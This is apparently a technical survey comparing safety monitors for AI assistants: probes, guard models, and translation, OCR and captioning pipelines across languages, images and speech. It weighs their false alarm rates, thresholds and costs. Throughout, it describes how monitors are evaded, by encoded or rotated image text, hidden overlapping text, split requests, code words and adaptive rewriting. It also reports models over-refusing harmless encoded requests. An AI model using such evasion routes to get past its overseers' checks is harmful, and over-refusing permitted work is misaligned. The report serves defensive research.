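For OMNIGUARD, Verma and colleagues trained separate classifiers for text, images and speech, using the activations of three different models. They didn't test whether a classifier trained on typed requests would catch the same requests in a photo, which would be the equivalent of training in English and testing in Swahili. *SALLIE* (2026) describes an internal monitor that trains its probes on a pooled set of text and images, although its threshold can differ between the two.

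### OMNIGUARD's results on images

Verma and colleagues report that OMNIGUARD averages 95.44% accuracy on six sets of images paired with questions and 79.70% on five sets of images containing disguised writing. The table regroups these eleven sets by where the harm lies and compares OMNIGUARD with VLMGuard, the strongest alternative, which they trained on the same data.

| Where the harm lies | Number of sets | OMNIGUARD | VLMGuard |
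|---|---|---|---|
| In the typed question | 2 | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| In the picture and question together | 3 | 93.7% | 86.9% |
| In plain writing in the image | 1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| In rotated or mirrored writing | 2 | 100% | 13.9% |
| In writing altered in other ways | 2 | 99.2% | 93.1% |
| In writing encoded in base64 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 20.44 points is the average over all eleven sets. OMNIGUARD leads by 6.7 points on the six image-and-question sets and by 36.9 on the five sets of disguised writing. Rotated and mirrored writing alone accounts for 15.7 of the 20.44 points. OMNIGUARD's lead on such writing is a real strength, but it is little evidence of how the two monitors compare on ordinary photos.

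OMNIGUARD's worst result is on base64, where it flagged only 0.4% of the requests. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard model for images, flagged 98.8% of them. It may flag these requests because the writing is unreadable, as AegisGuard Defensive seems to do with encoded text. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), assistants tested in early 2026 handled encoded content more safely in an image than as typed text, but that advantage had disappeared by August.

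All eleven sets seem to contain only harmful requests, so these accuracies don't measure false alarms. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares safety benchmarks and lists four of the collections used here as having no cases that test for oversensitivity. OMNIGUARD's failure on base64 is the best evidence that it doesn't flag everything.

The training data are another reason for caution, because they contain 3,024 harmful image-question pairs and only 517 harmless ones. A classifier that called everything harmful would be right 85% of the time. Verma and colleagues also used the same 517 harmless pairs to choose the layer, and all of them come from one test of general ability. The classifier could have learned to recognize that test's style and flag anything else. A fair check would use everyday photos from another source, including harmless photos of identity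 cards and bank letters.

### When the picture itself is harmful

None of OMNIGUARD's tests presents an image without a question. Some guard models built to check images alone do it very badly. In *SingGuard*'s (2026) image-only tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025 on weapons and 0.1875 on violence. SingGuard's own 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.914 across the image tests, and the best earlier open guard averaged 0.857.

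Zhu, Wen and colleagues (*OmniGuard*, 2025) found that Llama Guard 3 Vision labeled every picture in three image-only collections as safe. Its accuracy was still 64.2% because most of the pictures were harmless. Meta designed the model to check conversations about images, so it is the wrong tool for screening uploads.

Zhu and colleagues' guard model is also called OmniGuard, but it is unrelated to the internal monitor of Verma and colleagues. It was trained on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio, and it produces a written explanation for each verdict. On the three image collections, its 3-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 75.2 out of 100 and its larger version 74.9, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o and 75.2 for a general model with 235 billion parameters.

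To test whether the explanations helped, Zhu and colleagues trained another version of the guard on the labels alone. Explanations raised F1 by only 1.2 points on images and 2.1 on audio, but they helped more when the harm came from a combination of media. On those inputs, training on labels alone made the guard less accurate than the untrained model on two of three test sets, while training with explanations improved it on all three. To explain why a rooftop photo and the words "I want to fly" are worrying together, the guard probably has to connect them first.

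Zhu and colleagues also ran the transfer test that is missing for OMNIGUARD. They trained their guard on three of the four media and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 84.1% on the media used in training and 81.2% on the one left out. This suggests that developers don't need equally large sets of labelled examples for every medium. It doesn't show that safety training transfers to an unfamiliar medium, because the underlying model could already process all four and had some ability to judge harm.

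Image classifiers may also exclude combined harm by design. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google model that detects sexual, dangerous and violent images. The model's scope excludes harm that arises from a picture combined with the text on it, as well as conversations that mix images and text. The model could check the photo of the identity card, but not what the user wants to do with it.

### Extracting the writing

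If an image shows writing, an operator can extract the text and send it to an ordinary filter. A single wrong word can matter as much here as in translation. *AIRRI* (2026), a study of how to make documents hard for machines to read, also measured extraction errors on unaltered pages. On one set of assignments, the widely used program Tesseract got 10.7% of words wrong, EasyOCR 24.9% and the newer GOT-OCR2 63.3%. On a second set, GOT-OCR2 got only 6.9% wrong. If errors fell on words at random, Tesseract's error rate on the first set would mean misreading the word "fake" in about one note in nine.

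After the researchers altered the pages, Tesseract got every word wrong on the first set. This failure is at least easy to notice because the output is garbled or empty, and the operator can then send the image for closer review.

Extraction can also look successful when it has missed half the message. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, showed six closed models 300 images of two overlapping texts, both of which people could read. At high resolution, most of the models read one text almost as well as people did but hardly ever extracted the other in full. At low resolution, they could read only the text they had previously missed. A filter would have received a clean sentence with no sign that anything was missing. The same limit could affect the assistant, and a message it can't read is less dangerous, so the risk is greatest when the assistant and the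 extraction program process the image at different resolutions.

### Captioning the picture

Pictures without writing need a caption before a text-based filter can check them. *VLSBench* (2024) tested two models that accept images on 200 pairs of images and questions that were harmful mainly in combination. Both models refused clearly more often when captions by GPT-4o replaced the images.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. The researchers paired an unsafe image with two questions that had the same purpose, one openly harmful and one innocently worded. In the middle layers of two recent models, the activations for both versions were close in meaning but far apart along the direction associated with refusal. The models seem to react more to harmful words than to harmful situations, and a caption puts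 the situation into words. An internal monitor that probes the refusal direction could therefore miss the innocently worded version, even though the activations contain much of the same meaning.

Captions might help less when the danger lies in a small detail. In one of the everyday situations that Lou and colleagues collected, someone shows a picture of their equipment for a 60-kilometre bicycle ride, which doesn't include a helmet, and asks for suggestions. A caption could accurately list everything in the picture without mentioning the missing helmet. The collection tests whether an assistant warns well-meaning users, not whether it catches misuse, but a monitor could face the same problem.

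*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of filtering by caption. Classifiers received a post's text and a neutral description of its image or other media. One setup was right about 66% of the time. That result hardly changed across three captioning models, so another captioner of similar quality probably wouldn't fix the low accuracy. Another setup caught about 96% of the unsafe posts but was right only 50.5% to 52.0% of the time, because it flagged far too many safe ones.

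A neutral caption can omit the details that make a request harmful, because the captioning model isn't given the user's question. It may describe "an identity card on a table" and leave out the name on the card. An operator could include the question and prompt the model for relevant details, but the model would then have to determine why the image and question together might be harmful, which is the hardest part of monitoring.

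### Spoken requests

OMNIGUARD's accuracy on speech averaged 93.09% across nine test sets. Verma and colleagues made the training data by having a speech synthesizer, Kokoro, read their English text examples aloud, and they used the same synthesizer for at least five of the test sets. The scores therefore measure accuracy on clear, synthetic English and provide no evidence about accents, noisy rooms or other languages.

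Six of the spoken sets also exist as English text, which allows a comparison with a filter that receives a perfect transcript.

| Test sets | OMNIGUARD, speech | OMNIGUARD, English text | Llama Guard 3, English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five harmful-only sets | 95.3% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Jigsaw, harmful and harmless comments | 82.0% | 93.2% | 72.2% |

OMNIGUARD caught more harmful requests in speech than in text, but its speech version was 11 points less accurate on the only test set known to include harmless examples. The most likely explanation is that the speech classifier flags more requests overall, both harmful and harmless. The two versions also use different models and training languages, so speech itself may not be the cause.

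All of OMNIGUARD's lead over Llama Guard 3 on the harmful-only sets comes from SaladBench and Forbidden Questions. On the other three, Llama Guard 3 averages 98.1% and OMNIGUARD 97.3%. So with a good transcript, the choice of text filter matters more than whether the monitor processes the sound itself.

Real transcripts contain errors. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) tested a complete pipeline, including the transcription step. The pipeline transcribes speech with Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, and passes the transcript to a small text classifier. The classifier judged the content correctly in 93.6% of the clips in the paper's main speech test, and Gemini 3, which processed the audio directly, was correct in 93.4%. Half of the English examples in the paper's collection are harmless but chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the test is harder than most of those above.

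Part of the classifier's success came from training on transcription errors. Kang and colleagues converted written training examples into speech and back into text, which introduced typical mistakes. Without this step, the classifier's accuracy was 90.2%, so the extra training removed about a third of its errors. An operator who connects an ordinary text filter to a transcriber will probably lose some accuracy.

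The pipeline's text classifier, trained only on English, did much worse in other languages. Its F1 fell from 0.862 in English to an average of 0.620 in 16 other languages, with Hindi lowest at 0.562. Kang and colleagues regard this as strong generalization because the classifier beat the untrained model in every language. But if half of the translated examples are harmful, as in English, flagging everything would score 0.67, higher than the classifier scored in 13 of the 16 languages. A Swahili voice message would therefore need a multilingual filter or a translation step after transcription, and both transcription and translation would have to preserve the meaning of *bandia* ("fake").

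A transcript also leaves out everything but the words, such as a child's voice, an imitation of a public figure, or a gunshot or scream in the background. Kang and colleagues added a second classifier that works on the sound. On clips where both the voice and the words mattered, the combined system got both right 83.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3, although Gemini judged the words about equally well. The test required naming any imitated celebrity, which the sound classifier had been specifically trained to do, so the gap may be smaller for simpler questions, such as whether the speaker is a child.

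In principle, an internal monitor could use the voice as well as the words, if the assistant's model represents both. OMNIGUARD had little chance to learn this because the harm in its training data was always in the words. Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter guard also performed very differently across kinds of audio, with an F1 of 87.8 on written prompts read aloud by a synthesizer but 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. Harmful examples are rarer in MuTox, which could explain some of the drop, but success with synthesized prompts doesn't guarantee success with other speech.

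### When the writing is in another language

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared typed requests with requests written in images across 12 languages. Two of the models tested, PALO and PARROT, gained most of their multilingual ability late in training, while Qwen3-VL was trained on many languages throughout.

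| Share of answers that were unsafe | PALO | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, English | 24% to 33% (range for well-resourced languages) | 3% |
| Typed, Bengali | 6% | 16% |
| Writing in the image, English | up to 35% | 5% to 16% (range for all languages) |
| Writing in the image, Bengali, Hindi or Urdu | 0% to 4% | 5% to 16% (range for all languages) |

PALO rarely refused in Bengali and Urdu, the languages where it looks safest. Instead, it described imaginary scenes or repeated itself, which the judge counted as safe. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". When they asked the accompanying question in English and left the writing in the other language, unsafe answers became more common in several languages. Some of the apparent safety had therefore come from PALO and PARROT failing to follow the question.

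When requests were written in images, Qwen3-VL refused at most 21% of them in any language and answered at most 16% unsafely. At least 63% of its answers in each language were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe. Some of these may have been harmless advice and others irrelevant, so Malik and colleagues go a little far in describing the model's behaviour as genuine safety across languages.

A larger study found the same interaction between language and image. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. When the harm was mainly in the text, the models gave unsafe answers to 44.1% of pairs in English and Chinese and 47.9% in the other eight languages. When the harm was mainly in the image, the rate was higher in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight (31.7%). Shi and colleagues suggest that the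 models understood images less well when the writing and questions were in the other languages. Those eight include French, German and Spanish, so the difference might be larger for languages with little text.

Qwen3-VL was again an exception, as it was less safe in the other languages even when the harm was in the image (29.8% compared with 26.4%). As models get better at reading other scripts, they lose the protection that comes from misunderstanding requests.

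The form of the image mattered more than the language. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 21.2% of the time for pictures without writing, 35.5% for writing alone and 40.1% for a picture with writing below it. These models therefore most need a monitor for images that contain writing, but Verma and colleagues report no results for such images outside English. A probe trained on English might work on a photographed Swahili note if the assistant can read the note well, but this is untested. A filter that depends on text extraction gets no useful text when the request is in a script that the assistant can read but the extraction program can't.

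## How often do the monitors flag harmless requests?

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, and one in a thousand is harmful. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve flagged requests is harmful.

If a share p of the traffic is harmful, and the monitor has detection rate d and false positive rate f, then

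precision = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

In the example, precision is 8.3%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase it only to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms correct, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.09%, close to the 0.1% target in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Suppose that 5% of the requests are in Swahili and that the monitor's false positive rate is three times higher in Swahili than in the other languages. Suppose also that the share of harmful requests and the detection rate are the same in every language.

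| | Swahili | All other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 49,950 | 949,050 |
| False positive rate | 3% | 1% |
| False alarms | about 1,500 | about 9,490 |
| Correct alarms | 45 | 855 |
| Precision | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Swahili speakers send 5% of the harmless requests but get 14% of the false alarms. If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless requests has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in Swahili and an 18% chance in another language. The operator could easily miss this, because the extra false alarms in Swahili raise the overall false positive rate only from 1% to 1.1%.

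### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% needs to know what share of harmful requests a monitor catches at that rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured this for several monitors on the same 670 harmful and 750 harmless English requests. A third of the harmless requests came from XSTest and so resembled harmful ones.

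| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a guard model | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Probe trained to maximize AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard, an internal monitor | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model | 0.939 | 30.4% |

(The figures for the two probes are averages over 12 small models.)

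In the opening example, ShieldGemma would catch 304 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and WildGuard would catch 996 with the same number of false alarms. ShieldGemma can have a high AUROC (0.939) and still catch few harmful requests because AUROC counts every pair of a harmful and a harmless request equally, while the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate depends on how many harmful requests score above nearly all the harmless ones. If its scores for harmful and harmless requests followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to a detection rate of about 44%, so a low detection rate is largely to be expected.

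These detection rates are approximate. One percent of the 750 harmless requests is only seven or eight requests, so a few unusually high scores could move the threshold considerably.

### Do thresholds carry over to new data?

Tsatsos found that probes could still rank requests accurately after developers had trained new models from the original ones, but the thresholds were much less reliable. He trained the probes on the 450 prompts in XSTest, then tested them on ordinary instructions and on OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful.

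At the default threshold of a 50% estimated probability of harm, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and 0% to 3% of the ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to reasoning models derived from the original ones, they flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless requests. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042, so an operator who checked only AUROC after a model update would miss the extra false alarms.

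Thresholds could also miss harmful requests. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench, because the toxic requests scored lower. Changing the threshold would solve only part of the problem, because the probes also scored some harmless requests in OR-Bench above toxic ones. Their AUROC on that dataset ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the characters in the text.

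Resetting the threshold can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a probe applied to versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety had deteriorated after a small amount of further training. Resetting the threshold with 100 harmless prompts and no new harmful examples raised the probe's balanced accuracy from 60.2% to 71.3%, which is still poor, since guessing gives 50%.

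In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested whether monitors kept to a target false positive rate. They compared four probes with two text-based monitors on answers from Qwen2.5 32B, choosing each threshold on one set of answers and testing it on another.

| Monitors | False positive rate, target 1% | False positive rate, target 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Four probes | 2.5% to 6.8% | 10.4% to 19.0% |
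| Two text-based monitors | 0.2% to 2.1% | 5.6% to 6.2% |

The thresholds depended on just 51 safe answers, too few to set a 1% threshold accurately, since a single false alarm gave a rate of about 2%. The text-based monitors used the same 51 answers and came closer to their targets, which suggests that the probes' scores were also less stable. All the answers, safe or harmful, were responses to prompts designed to get around the model's safety training, so the results don't show how often the monitors would flag everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe.

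When the monitors instead checked answers as the model wrote them, the best probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe answers, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard. It also caught slightly fewer harmful answers (91.3% compared with 94.8%). The test included 172 safe answers, so the false alarm rates represent three and ten answers, respectively.

### Harmless requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording, where only one asks for something harmful. The two Swahili banking questions would make such a pair. Language models drafted the requests in English, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

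In the current version of the paper, difference-of-means probes on five models had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful and harmless requests covered different subjects. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. In an earlier version, with three models and 163 pairs, it fell further, to between 0.590 and 0.690.

Even so, the probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs. But a monitor uses one threshold for all topics. Suppose a harmful banking request scores 0.6 and its harmless partner 0.5, while a harmful question about medicines scores 0.9 and its partner 0.8. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the banking request also flags the harmless question about medicines.

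Schwarz tried several probes, setting each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a separate collection.

| Type of probe | Harmful requests caught, matched pairs | Harmless requests flagged, matched pairs | Harmless requests flagged, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Logistic regression and two curved classifiers | 20% to 67% | 0% to 21% | 0% |
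| Two probes that adjust for how activations vary | 87% to 97% | 13% to 26% | not tested |

The difference-of-means probes looked excellent on XSTest but flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. The probes in the last row did much better, perhaps partly because their training collection covered 43 categories of harmful and harmless requests. They flagged one of 479 harmless requests (0.2%) in the data used to set their thresholds, but their false positive rate on the matched pairs was at least 60 times higher.

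Training on matched pairs, an obvious remedy for false alarms, can shift them to other harmless requests. In the earlier version of the paper, classifiers trained on the pairs and set to catch 95% of the harmful requests in them flagged 80% to 100% of the harmless requests in XSTest, probably because they had learned features peculiar to the pairs. In the current version, even a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.955 after training on matched pairs, so word choice alone still separated many of the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

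Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found a similar shift in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They set a linear probe's threshold using ordinary instructions with one or two alarming words added. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of another kind of harmless request, written with the elaborate framing that people use to get around safety training. The models refused about 4% of those requests.

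A model's refusals are a useful baseline because the operator gets them without adding a monitor. Across 15 models, the median model refused 32% of reworded harmful requests and 4.5% of reworded harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused, then compared how many harmful ones the monitors caught.

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught |
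|---|---|
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 training examples of each kind | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading the last token before the answer | 44% |

The last result is the highest, but the scores at that position largely track whether the model refuses. Such a monitor might catch requests the model nearly refused but miss those it showed no tendency to refuse. It would also tend to flag harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

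### Which languages get more false alarms?

None of these results compares false alarms between languages, but *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* reports a fall in AUROC outside English that implies large differences. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, its Qwen probe would have to flag about 0.5% of the hard negatives in English, 21% in Hindi, 56% in Swahili and 86% in Amharic to catch 90% of harmful requests in each language. Setting a separate threshold for each language could equalize the false alarm rates, but it would let many more harmful Swahili and Amharic requests through.

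Guard models can be just as uneven across languages. The smallest version of HaloGuard flagged harmless requests about three times as often in Hindi as in English, although its training data included Hindi.

In a translate-then-filter pipeline, a mistranslation can cause a false alarm. The Swahili verb *kupiga* means "to hit", but *kupiga picha* means "to take a photo", so "Nataka kumpiga picha mtoto wangu" means "I want to take a photo of my child". A translator that took the verb literally and dropped the word for "photo" would produce "I want to hit my child", which an English filter should flag. A good translator should know such a common expression, but rarer idioms, slang and regional expressions are more likely to be mistranslated.

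Translation can cause many false alarms. In X-Guard's test, translating text into another language and back raised the false positive rate from 1% to 23%. The test didn't measure the effect of idioms separately.

A better translator would do less damage, but even occasional errors matter. Suppose it garbles 4% of harmless requests, roughly the share of poor translations that native speakers found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, and the filter flags 40% of those, as estimated earlier for X-Guard. If the filter's false positive rate on everything else is 1%, the overall rate is

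0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 40% = 2.6%

Bad translations would then cause more than half of all false alarms. The estimate is rough because those native speakers checked translations from English, and another filter might treat garbled text differently. English speakers would avoid the extra false alarms because the pipeline doesn't translate their requests.

### Tests with no harmless requests

Many of the benchmarks behind the monitors' best results contain almost no harmless requests. They can show that a monitor misses harmful requests in Yoruba or in rotated writing, but not whether it would let harmless ones through. They include most of the text benchmarks for OMNIGUARD and MrGuard and, apparently, all of OMNIGUARD's image sets.

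In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests can conceal. They replaced letters with similar-looking characters in both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes, then put the altered requests in a template that included a note about the encoding. They counted how often four models refused.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, encoded | Harmless requests refused, encoded | Harmless requests refused, plain text |
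|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 63% | 1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 30% | 11% |

Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, although it looks safest when only the harmful ones are counted. These are refusals by models rather than flags from monitors, but a test containing only encoded harmful requests would also hide a monitor's tendency to flag both kinds equally often.

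The researchers also read eleven papers on attacks that transform requests, including *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, and two benchmarks of excessive refusal. They report that the attack studies transform harmful requests, while the benchmarks leave their harmless requests untransformed. To fill this gap, tests of a multilingual monitor would need to translate or encode harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones.

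Translated harmless requests would still miss much of what people ordinarily write, so an operator also needs requests written by native speakers. A hundred in each language would be too few to detect the difference in the opening example, since a monitor would be expected to flag one request at a 1% rate and three at a 3% rate. With a thousand, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

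## What does each approach cost, and do they work better together?

A monitor uses computing time on every request, harmless or not. Verma and colleagues measured how long several monitors took on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, in English, Spanish, French, Telugu and base64. OMNIGUARD took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard, a guard model with about a billion parameters, and 87.25 seconds for Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard, the closest rival to OMNIGUARD on the multilingual benchmarks, took 409.90 seconds.

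These times appear to be totals for the whole collection, averaged over the five languages. If so, Llama Guard 3 takes about 168 milliseconds per request, DuoGuard takes about 9, and OMNIGUARD takes less than 0.1. In the DecipherGuard tests, one check by Llama Guard 3 took 333 milliseconds, which supports this reading.

### What the 0.04 seconds leaves out

The time given for OMNIGUARD covers only its small classifier, which uses activations that Llama 3.3 70B has already computed. This measure is fair if Llama is also the assistant, in which case the classifier adds only about 4 million multiplications per request.

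If the assistant is a different model, the operator would have to run Llama just to screen requests. Llama has 70 billion parameters and Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, so Llama needs almost nine times as much computation per token. Stopping at layer 57, where OMNIGUARD takes its activations, would reduce that to about six times.

The operator also needs access to the activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks, even when the model is available to download. Such a company could run a smaller open model alongside the assistant and probe that instead, but it would have to pay for a second model, as it would with a guard. It would also lose the main advantage of internal monitoring, because the smaller model may understand less Swahili than the assistant.

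### What would a million translations cost?

The price depends on how long the requests are. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that users' messages averaged 296 tokens in its own collection of chatbot conversations and 70 in another large one, LMSYS-Chat-1M. At roughly four characters per token, those averages are about 1,200 and 300 characters.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists a standard rate of $20 per million characters. At that rate, translating a million short requests averaging 300 characters costs $6,000. AWS's *Amazon Translate pricing* lists $15 per million characters, which lowers the total to $4,500, but the service covers only 75 languages.

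A small language model is far cheaper. OpenAI charges $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano. Suppose a short request takes 140 tokens in its original language, twice as many as in English, and the instruction to translate it adds 60. Translating a million such requests then takes 200 million input tokens and 70 million output tokens, which cost 200 × $0.05 + 70 × $0.40 = $38. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a more capable model, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, and twice as much after that.

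| Translator | A million short requests | A million long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| AWS | $4,500 | $18,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 2026 price | $413 | $1,620 |
| GPT-5 nano | $38 | $153 |

(The table ignores free allowances and volume discounts.)

Answering the short requests with Gemini 3.7 Flash would cost about $1,700 if the answers average 430 tokens, double the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A conventional translation service could therefore cost around three times as much as the assistant. The small model costs very little, but it may mistranslate more often or refuse to translate harmful text. It may also reason before it translates, which would add $80 at 200 tokens of reasoning per request.

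An operator only needs to translate messages that aren't in English. English made up 53% of the messages in WildChat and 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so between 22% and 47% would need translation. The operator should identify the language on its own machines, because Google Cloud charges as much to detect a language as to translate.

### Delay, data and upkeep

| | Delay before the first word | Labelled training data | When the assistant's model changes |
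|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitor | Almost none | A few thousand examples, often translated from English | Needs a new probe and new thresholds |
| Translate-then-filter | Translation, then filtering | English examples only | Keeps working |
| Guard model | One check, which can overlap with the assistant's own processing | From about 15,000 examples to nearly two million | Keeps working |
| Output classifier | The whole answer, or very little if it checks the answer as it appears | Examples of answers as well as requests | Needs testing on the new model's answers |

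OMNIGUARD can finish before the assistant writes anything, because it needs only the first 57 of Llama's 81 layers. A translator has to write out the whole request in English before the filter can start. At 100 tokens per second, translation takes 0.7 seconds for a short request and 3 seconds for a long one. The operator could let the assistant start writing in the meantime and hold back the answer until the filter finishes. This would waste some computation on blocked requests, but those are rare.

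Probes need much less training data than guard models. Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training examples. But every approach needs labelled examples in each language to test its thresholds.

A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so a new model usually needs a new probe. Retraining takes little compute. If OMNIGUARD's 103,600 training texts average 100 tokens, the new model would process about as much text as in 75,000 of the short requests above. Testing takes more work, since Tsatsos found that thresholds could become unreliable even when the old probe still ranked requests well. Translation pipelines and guard models don't depend on the assistant, but a translation company may update its own model, and the operator should then repeat the tests.

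### Google's probes for Gemini

The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues described in January 2026 are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble ordinary security questions. They use activations from a layer halfway through the model, and their main training set contained just 3,175 examples.

Long prompts were the main problem. The harmless ones in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code, and the harmful ones contained a short request amid similar material. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better than the averaging probe, missing 88% of the harmful ones. In simplified form, it computes

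score = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where vᵢ measures how harmful token i appears and aᵢ is its weight. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have a weight of 1,000 and all the others have a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones hold 91% of the total weight. In a prompt of a million tokens they hold only 1%, so they barely affect the score.

Taking a maximum lets a short harmful passage score about the same in a prompt of any length. A MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests keeps the highest ten-token average instead. However, a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score high by accident, as one version of MultiMax shows.

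| Monitor | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised requests missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with long training prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
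| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The selected probe nearly matches Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The two work better together. In the cascade, the probe passes requests with very low scores, flags those with very high ones, and sends the rest to Flash, which decides. The cascade's error was lowest when it consulted Flash on about 8% of cases (an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting). At 8%, the cascade costs roughly a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. Its error was also lower than that of either monitor alone, which is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. But the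 error bars are wide, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

Attackers who adapt to the monitor can still get past it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to disguise their purpose, the selected probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. They also found that giving the rewriting model feedback on its failures worked no better than having it start over each time. This suggests that operators should watch for users who keep trying, as well as judge each request separately.

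### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from January 2026, covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system checked requests and answers separately, so people could get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the assistant use code words that made sense only alongside the request. An exchange classifier, which checks the answer as it appears, together with the request, made both methods harder. But it needed 50% more computation, so the researchers looked for ways to use it less.

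The solution was to screen every exchange with a lightweight check and examine only the suspicious ones closely. The table compares four versions of this system. An attack method counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computation (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
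| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

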